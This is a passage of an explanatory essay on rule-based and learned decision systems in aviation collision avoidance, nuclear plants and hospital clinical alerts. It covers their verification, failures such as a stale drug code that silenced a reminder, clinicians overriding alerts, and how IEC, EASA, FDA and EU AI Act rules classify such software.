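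TCAS II mostly projects the two aircraft along their current paths and relies on fixed safety margins for everything else. Wide margins cause alerts in many harmless encounters, and narrow ones make alerts too late in some dangerous encounters. ACAS X can reduce both collisions and needless alerts because it can wait when delay adds little risk and act early otherwise. In its developers' simulations, it lowered both the risk of collision and the number of alerts compared with TCAS II, by amounts that depended on the version and the airspace simulated.

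Nobody could check the table by reading it, so the developers relied mainly on simulation. They used American radar recordings to build a statistical model of how aircraft behave near one another, and generated millions of encounters from it. They ran each encounter with TCAS II, with ACAS X and with no system, and counted how often two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Engineers and pilots also looked for advice that was safe but unhelpful, such as alerts during a normal approach to parallel runways. When they found some, they changed the penalties and recomputed the table. Test flights followed, and the standards for the airliner version came out in 2018.

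Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues tried to prove the table safe. They worked out mathematically when advice is guaranteed to keep two aircraft apart, given assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. They then compared those conditions with a version of the table still in development and found entries that conflicted with them. A table is well suited to this kind of comparison because every entry can be looked up, although no entry comes with a reason.

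This is the clearest case of another method outperforming hand-written rules on safety itself, even though designers in the field had spent decades refining those rules. People specified the penalties and most of the assumptions for the better method, and the computer worked out what followed from them, so it was not a learned model in the usual sense. Experts still decided what mattered, which they were good at, but no longer set thresholds by hand.

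### A network in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, needed a table of about two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft computer. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early version of the table, which cut the storage to a few megabytes. The networks only approximate the table, so somebody has to show that the differences are harmless.

Guy Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on these networks in 2017. It proved several useful properties, including the one about an approaching aircraft straight ahead. On other questions it ran out of time, and on some it found inputs for which a network violated the property. Newer solvers can settle most of the same questions in seconds, and researchers now use the set as a routine benchmark.

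But each of those properties concerns a single piece of advice, and a collision results from a series of them. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together. Even assuming perfect sensors, a drone that obeys instantly and another aircraft that flies in a straight line, they found cases in which following the networks' advice led to a collision. The networks were an early research prototype, so this is not evidence against ACAS X in service, but it shows that proving properties of individual pieces of advice does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision. One proposed remedy, related to the Simplex architecture, keeps the table on board and uses it wherever nobody has proved that the network agrees with it.

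### Advice for reactor operators

Nuclear power had an obvious use for expert systems after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. But the operators, surrounded by alarms, believed the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency supply, and the core partly melted.

REACTOR was an expert system designed to help operators in such a situation. William Nelson described it in 1982, when the engineering company EG&G Idaho was developing it. Like MYCIN, it used if-then rules. It could reason forwards from instrument readings or backwards from a suspected accident. A typical rule would be that if pressure is falling in the cooling circuit and rising in the containment building, coolant is leaking into the building.

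Nelson expected some accidents to match none of the rules, so he gave REACTOR a second method for them. It used diagrams of the ways to keep the plant safe, such as the pumps and water sources that can cool the core. If the program could not identify the accident, it could still look for working equipment and suggest a way to restore cooling. This is a thoughtful way to handle brittleness, since operators can often protect a reactor before they know what is wrong with it.

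REACTOR remained a research system. Operators most needed advice on accidents they had little experience of, and the experts who would have had to write and validate the rules had little experience of them either. A computer manufacturer could test XCON on real orders every week, but reactor accidents were too rare for REACTOR to be tested in the same way.

Automation went further at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where engineers tested equipment for recycling a crew's air and water. Their control software, a layered controller with hand-written procedures, ran this small process plant on its own most of the time and let people step in when needed. It was closer to Remote Agent than to an advisory expert system. The engineers had hoped to supervise tests from their offices, but their colleagues found this too radical a change to accept at once. They therefore automated routine control first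 and gained experience before attempting the rest.

### What the standards allow

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plant safe. It sets four safety integrity levels. For a system in continuous use, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours on average, and level 4 fewer than one in 100 million. Testing alone cannot practically establish level 4, because by the rule of three it would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

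The standard therefore also lists techniques for developing the software and grades each by level. For "artificial intelligence – fault correction", it makes no recommendation at level 1 and rates the technique "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. A developer may still use the technique at those levels but has to justify it. The entry dates from the late 1990s, and its explanatory notes refer to rules that developers might derive from the specification, so it was evidently meant for something much like an expert system. People now often quote the entry against neural networks, but it counts at least as strongly against letting a rule base decide how to correct faults in a running plant.

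Under IEC 61508, however, engineers routinely build shutdown systems from simple hand-written rules, such as closing a valve when pressure passes a limit. The standard's objection applies to software that works out a response for itself, not to if-then rules whose every response somebody specified in advance.

A later technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), replaces the single entry with a more useful scheme that classifies AI by both its role and its technology. A model that makes a safety decision by itself needs much stronger evidence than one that only helps engineers during development, or one that separate equipment prevents from affecting safety. The technology falls into three classes. Developers can assess the first with existing safety standards, the second needs additional methods, and the third has no known adequate methods. A small, fixed rule base would presumably belong in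 the first class and a large language model in the third, though the class also depends on how the technology is used. Another specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to turn this guidance into requirements.

Aviation regulators have made a similar distinction. Ordinary airborne software has to meet the DO-178C standard, under which developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. This works well for hand-written logic such as TCAS II but not for a neural network, because no line of code or single parameter corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a runway".

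The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance on what it calls learning assurance. Developers have to show that their training data cover the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, that the model works on new data from those conditions, and that the system can detect when it is outside them. EASA has started with models that assist people or work alongside them, and has left more independent systems for later. In late 2025 it opened a consultation on its first detailed regulatory proposals for AI.

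In its plans, EASA also classes logic- and knowledge-based systems, including expert systems, as AI, but its 2025 proposals dealt with learned models and left logic-based systems to later work. The maker of a rule-based adviser for pilots can already use the ordinary software process to show that the program applies its rules correctly. That process takes the requirements as given, so the maker needs separate evidence that the rules give pilots good advice.

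## Rule-based advice in hospitals

Hospitals offer better evidence than aviation or nuclear power on whether rules give good advice, because they apply many rules to real patients every day. If a physician prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, the hospital's computer will usually warn her before the order goes through. Similar alerts warn of dangerous drug combinations and overdue tests.

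These alerts are the most widespread descendants of the expert system. Most apply one rule at a time, with no certainty factors and little or no chaining, so they are much simpler than MYCIN. MYCIN's biggest practical problem was that physicians had to answer its questions. The alerts avoid this by taking their facts from the patient's electronic record.

### A reminder about the thyroid

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, can make the thyroid gland underactive or overactive. *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* (2026) followed patients for 18 months after they started long-term treatment. Among those who had at least one thyroid test in that time, 18.1% developed an underactive thyroid and 7.3% an overactive one. Guidelines call for a test every six months, but 17.3% of the 1,306 patients had none on record.

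Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a rule to prevent such lapses. In simplified form, it says that if a patient takes amiodarone and has had no thyroid test in the past year, the program should suggest one. For an imaginary patient, it would work like this:

1. A physician opens the patient's record, which starts the program.
2. The program searches the patient's list of medicines for the code that stands for amiodarone, and finds a current prescription.
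3. It searches the laboratory results for the code that stands for a thyroid test. The latest result is 14 months old.
4. Both conditions hold, so the program displays the reminder.

The physician sees the word "amiodarone", but the program compares only codes, so the rule works only as long as its code matches the one in the record.

### What alerts achieve

Reminders of this kind are about as old as MYCIN. In an experiment that Clement McDonald published in 1976, a set of rules picked out problems for physicians to act on. The physicians acted on 51% of these problems when they received a printed reminder and on 22% when they didn't. They already knew what to do, so the rules helped mainly by making up for lapses of attention.

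Later trials found smaller benefits. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 108 studies with about 1.2 million patients. On average, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, or about one extra patient in 17. The results varied widely, and the most successful quarter of trials reported gains of 10 to 62 percentage points.

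The effect on patients' health was much harder to see. In the 30 trials that measured it, the share of patients who reached a target such as healthy blood pressure rose by a median of only 0.3 percentage points. This isn't very surprising, since a reminder to order a thyroid test helps only if the physician orders it, the result is abnormal and treatment follows.

A hospital can't assume that an accurate alert is harmless. Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested alerts for sudden kidney injury on 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. The rule applied a standard definition to blood-test results, so the diagnosis was rarely in doubt. Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those whose physicians saw no alert. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those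 in the group without alerts. Those two hospitals had only 765 of the patients, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference, so it may be partly due to chance.

### A rule that stopped firing

In 2009 the code for amiodarone changed at Brigham and Women's, but nobody updated the alert rule, which still checked for the old code. The alert kept firing for patients who had started the drug earlier, because their records still contained the old code. It did not fire for new patients, so the total number of alerts fell gradually. ThinkReliability's *EHR Alert Failure* reports that staff noticed and fixed the problem in February 2013, more than three years later.

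The fault was in the link between the rule and the data, so a program that checked the rule's logic for conflicts and gaps would have found nothing wrong. A trace wouldn't have helped either, because a rule that doesn't fire produces no conclusion to explain. A physician could have discovered the fault only by noticing that a reminder was missing, and people rely on reminders for things they might otherwise forget.

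Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, describe this failure and three others at the same hospital:

- Somebody accidentally edited a rule about testing children for lead, and it stopped working.
- A software upgrade produced a large number of false alerts.
- A fault in an outside system for classifying drugs led an alert to recommend drugs such as aspirin to patients who were already taking one.

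They also surveyed the physicians in charge of computer systems at other hospitals. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had experienced at least one malfunction, and AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* notes that most had seen one in the past 12 months. According to Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*, 62% blamed upgrades to the record software, 62% blamed changed codes or data fields, and 41% blamed rules switched on or off by mistake. The sample is small, and people who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found the same patterns across organisations and record systems.

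Even a correct code can lead to wrong advice if the rule's author puts it in the wrong list. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine failures that involved the way a patient takes a drug. For example, a rule about drugs that act on the whole body should ignore skin creams and eye drops. If its list includes them, the program may warn about eye drops that barely reach the blood. It may also count a cream as the drug the rule is checking for, and so fail to recommend the tablets the patient needs.

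Thorough testing before launch catches some of these faults. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes a rule-based program that warns when a transplant patient's laboratory results make a drug unsafe. At first, bugs caused it to miss 24% of the problems it should have found. The developers kept fixing bugs until it found every problem in their test cases. However, testing before launch can't catch a fault that appears when somebody changes a code three years later.

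A hospital can watch for that by counting how often each alert fires. If an alert fires ten times a day on average and its firings are independent, the chance of a day with none is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, so a silent day almost certainly means a fault. But an alert that fires once a month on average will be silent in about 37% of months (e⁻¹) even when it works. Counting is also a poor way to detect a slow decline like the one in Boston. A more direct check is to run the rule every night on an imaginary patient kept in the system who should always trigger the alert, with the prescription entered afresh each time under the current codes.

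### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

A hospital's rules can also work as designed and still have no effect, because clinicians can usually override an alert. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) consider alert fatigue unavoidable when a few useful alerts are mixed with many irrelevant ones.

Karen Nanji and colleagues measured how often clinicians at Brigham and Women's and related clinics overrode medication alerts. In a 2014 study of outpatients, clinicians overrode 52.6% of alerts, and reviewers judged 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. In a 2018 study of hospital inpatients, clinicians overrode about 73%, and about 60% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. If the inpatient sample was typical, clinicians followed about 270 of every 1,000 inpatient alerts, rightly dismissed 440 and wrongly dismissed 290.

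These averages hide large differences between kinds of alert. In the outpatient study, 92% of overrides of allergy warnings were appropriate, compared with only 12% of overrides of advice about patients with weak kidneys. An allergy warning is often out of date or refers to a mild reaction, whereas a patient's kidney function is easy to overlook. A high override rate may therefore mean either that the rule is poor or that clinicians are ignoring a good one, and somebody has to review individual cases to find out which.

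Clinicians don't necessarily act on more specific alerts much more often. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (2024) reports a pilot trial of alerts about two blood thinners. The most common reason for an alert was that the dose of one of them was too low. Clinicians changed the prescription in 83 of 243 encounters, or 34.2%.

Alerts that clinicians cannot dismiss can prevent dangerous prescriptions, but they can also block justified ones. A trial by Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that almost completely blocked clinicians from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a common antibiotic that can cause bleeding when combined with it. Clinicians dropped the second drug after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the group without the block. But the block delayed treatment that four patients needed, and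 the researchers stopped the trial early. The people who wrote the rule could not list every case in which the combination was justified.

A learned model can also decide which alerts to show. Siru Liu and colleagues (2022) trained one on the logs of about 3.5 million medication alerts at University of Utah Health. When required to keep 99% of the alerts that clinicians had acted on, the model could hide 54% of all alerts. The share of displayed alerts that clinicians acted on would have risen from about 9% to 19%.

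The model would greatly reduce interruptions, but it learned from what clinicians did, whether or not they were right. Out of every 1,000 alerts, it would hide about 540, nearly all of which clinicians had ignored. If 40% of those decisions were wrong, as in Nanji's inpatient sample, it would hide about 216 alerts that deserved a response. Hiding an alert that a physician would have ignored anyway does little immediate harm, but it makes the mistake permanent, because no other physician can respond to the alert and nobody will see a reason to improve it.

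Fixing the rules is slower but keeps them readable. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, argue that alert overrides vary too much with circumstances for one remedy to work everywhere. They aimed to find and correct faulty alerts while keeping those that improve care.

### Reasons that a rule leaves out

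Showing clinicians the reasons for alerts ought to help if they wrongly dismiss some and might wrongly obey others. But MYCIN's rules lacked justifications, which became a problem when William Clancey tried to use them to teach medical students. His paper *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) gives examples.

One rule was against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. It didn't include the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently stain the teeth. A physician needs to know this to recognize when to break the rule, such as when no other drug will save the child's life.

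Another rule used a patient's alcoholism as evidence about the cause of meningitis, but it first checked that the patient was over 17. Age had no direct bearing on that conclusion. The rule's author added the check to stop the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. A student reading the trace would see both conditions but couldn't tell that only one was medical evidence.

The thyroid reminder has the same limitation. It can show the prescription and the date of the last test, but it can't show how amiodarone affects the thyroid unless somebody adds that explanation.

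### Experiments on explanations and reliance

Even a completely readable model may not help people notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple weighted formula. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. Both groups saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

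Participants who saw a formula with two factors were better at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats, they followed those predictions no more closely than people shown an eight-factor black-box model. They would have done better on average by accepting the predictions unchanged.

Participants then saw a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is far too much for such a small flat. Participants who could see this weight corrected the price less than those who couldn't, in both the first experiment and a repeat with lower prices. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, but not for people who also saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms.

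Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the flat itself. The participants were members of the public pricing flats, so physicians reading a familiar rule might behave differently. The result still weakens the claim that readability alone lets users catch errors. The readable formula did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom flat by using the weights to work out where the model would fail. Reading a model may therefore be more useful to someone auditing it at leisure than to someone using it on one case after another.

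A 2026 experiment produced a more favourable result for explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no help. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, including its mistakes, each in a different format.

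| Advice shown | Radiologists | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 30 | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

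According to the study, step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge when to trust the advice. This reasoning clearly worked better than the ranked list, which radiologists followed even when the first diagnosis was wrong. But radiologists who saw hardly any explanation rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw all the steps. The comparison also rests on few mistakes, since GPT-4 was wrong in five of the 20 cases without an explanation and in four with the steps.

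Part of the benefit came from better advice rather than better judgement. Asking GPT-4 for its steps made it right in one more case, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points separating those two groups of radiologists. Radiologists who saw the steps still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. The steps had no significant effect when the researchers compared only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but that comparison left out many of the cases in which advice mattered most. GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists.

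Neither experiment tested hospital rules, which are usually shorter than GPT-4's reasoning and, unlike that reasoning, show the steps the system actually computed. But the experiments show that the format of an explanation can matter as much as whether there is one, so before a hospital relies on clinicians to catch an alert's errors, it should test how they respond to the alert's explanation.

### What the American regulator exempts

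American law nevertheless gives considerable weight to whether a clinician can review the reasons. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its makers intend it for diagnosis or treatment, but a law that Congress passed in 2016 exempts some decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

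- It does not analyse medical images, signals from test equipment, or patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
- It works with medical information of the kind clinicians use in making decisions, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
- It supports a health professional's judgement about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and does not replace it. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
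- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Ordinary alerts fit these conditions well. The FDA's examples of exempt software include warnings about drug interactions and allergies, reminders that a diabetic patient is due for a blood test, and a flag for low potassium when a physician prescribes the heart drug digoxin. The FDA recommends that software show the basis for its advice by identifying its inputs and sources, describing its logic and validation in plain language, and pointing out missing data. It also warns against overloading the clinician with information, which is consistent with what Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found.

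Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, however readable its rules are, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review them. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if it uses only one simple rule. The FDA worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when people are in a hurry.

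The FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a specific antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. MYCIN did something close to this. But meningitis can kill within hours, so MYCIN's advice on it would probably count as time-critical, and MYCIN would not be exempt despite its excellent trace.

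Learned models can qualify too, if their makers disclose enough. In one of the FDA's examples, a model trained on 100,000 cases recommends what to do after a mammogram. It doesn't qualify because its makers don't adequately explain its inputs, the make-up of its training and test data, or which factors most influenced a recommendation. The law therefore doesn't favour rules as such, but these explanations are much easier to write for a short rule from a published guideline.

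In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics thought the 2022 version imposed conditions that the law didn't contain and held back useful software. The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the law's conditions in other ways.

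The fourth condition doesn't address the kind of failure that happened in Boston, because a clinician can't review the basis of a thyroid reminder that never appeared. The FDA notes that automation bias can lead people to follow bad advice, and also to do nothing because no prompt appeared. Because such reminders are exempt from device regulation, finding these failures is mostly up to hospitals and software vendors.

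### How the EU classifies rules

To count as an AI system under the EU AI Act, a program must "infer" how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The Act covers systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded, but not systems that only carry out operations using rules defined solely by people.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) classify expert systems as AI and give early programs for medical diagnosis as a prominent example. MYCIN would therefore count as AI, even though people wrote all its rules and it learned nothing from data. The guidelines exclude "basic data processing", which follows fixed human-written rules without machine learning or logical inference. One of their examples is a database search for customers who bought a certain product last month.

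The thyroid reminder is much closer to that search than to MYCIN. It looks for patients who have one code but no recent instance of another, so a hospital could reasonably argue that it isn't AI. That argument would be weaker if the vendor ran the same rule in an inference engine that could chain it with others, although physicians would see the same reminder.

The guidelines don't apply this distinction consistently. They list search methods among the techniques that make a system AI, then exclude a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a hand-written formula. They also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the expert systems that count as AI. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties made a similar complaint in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), when the Commission first published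 the guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no duties under the AI Act, which reserves its strictest requirements for prohibited and high-risk uses. A program can also fall outside the Act's definition of AI and still be unsafe. Robodebt's averaging rule, for example, would probably have counted as basic data processing. Software outside the Act can still be a medical device under separate EU law, so a hospital vendor may have to prove that its rules are safe whether or not they count as AI.
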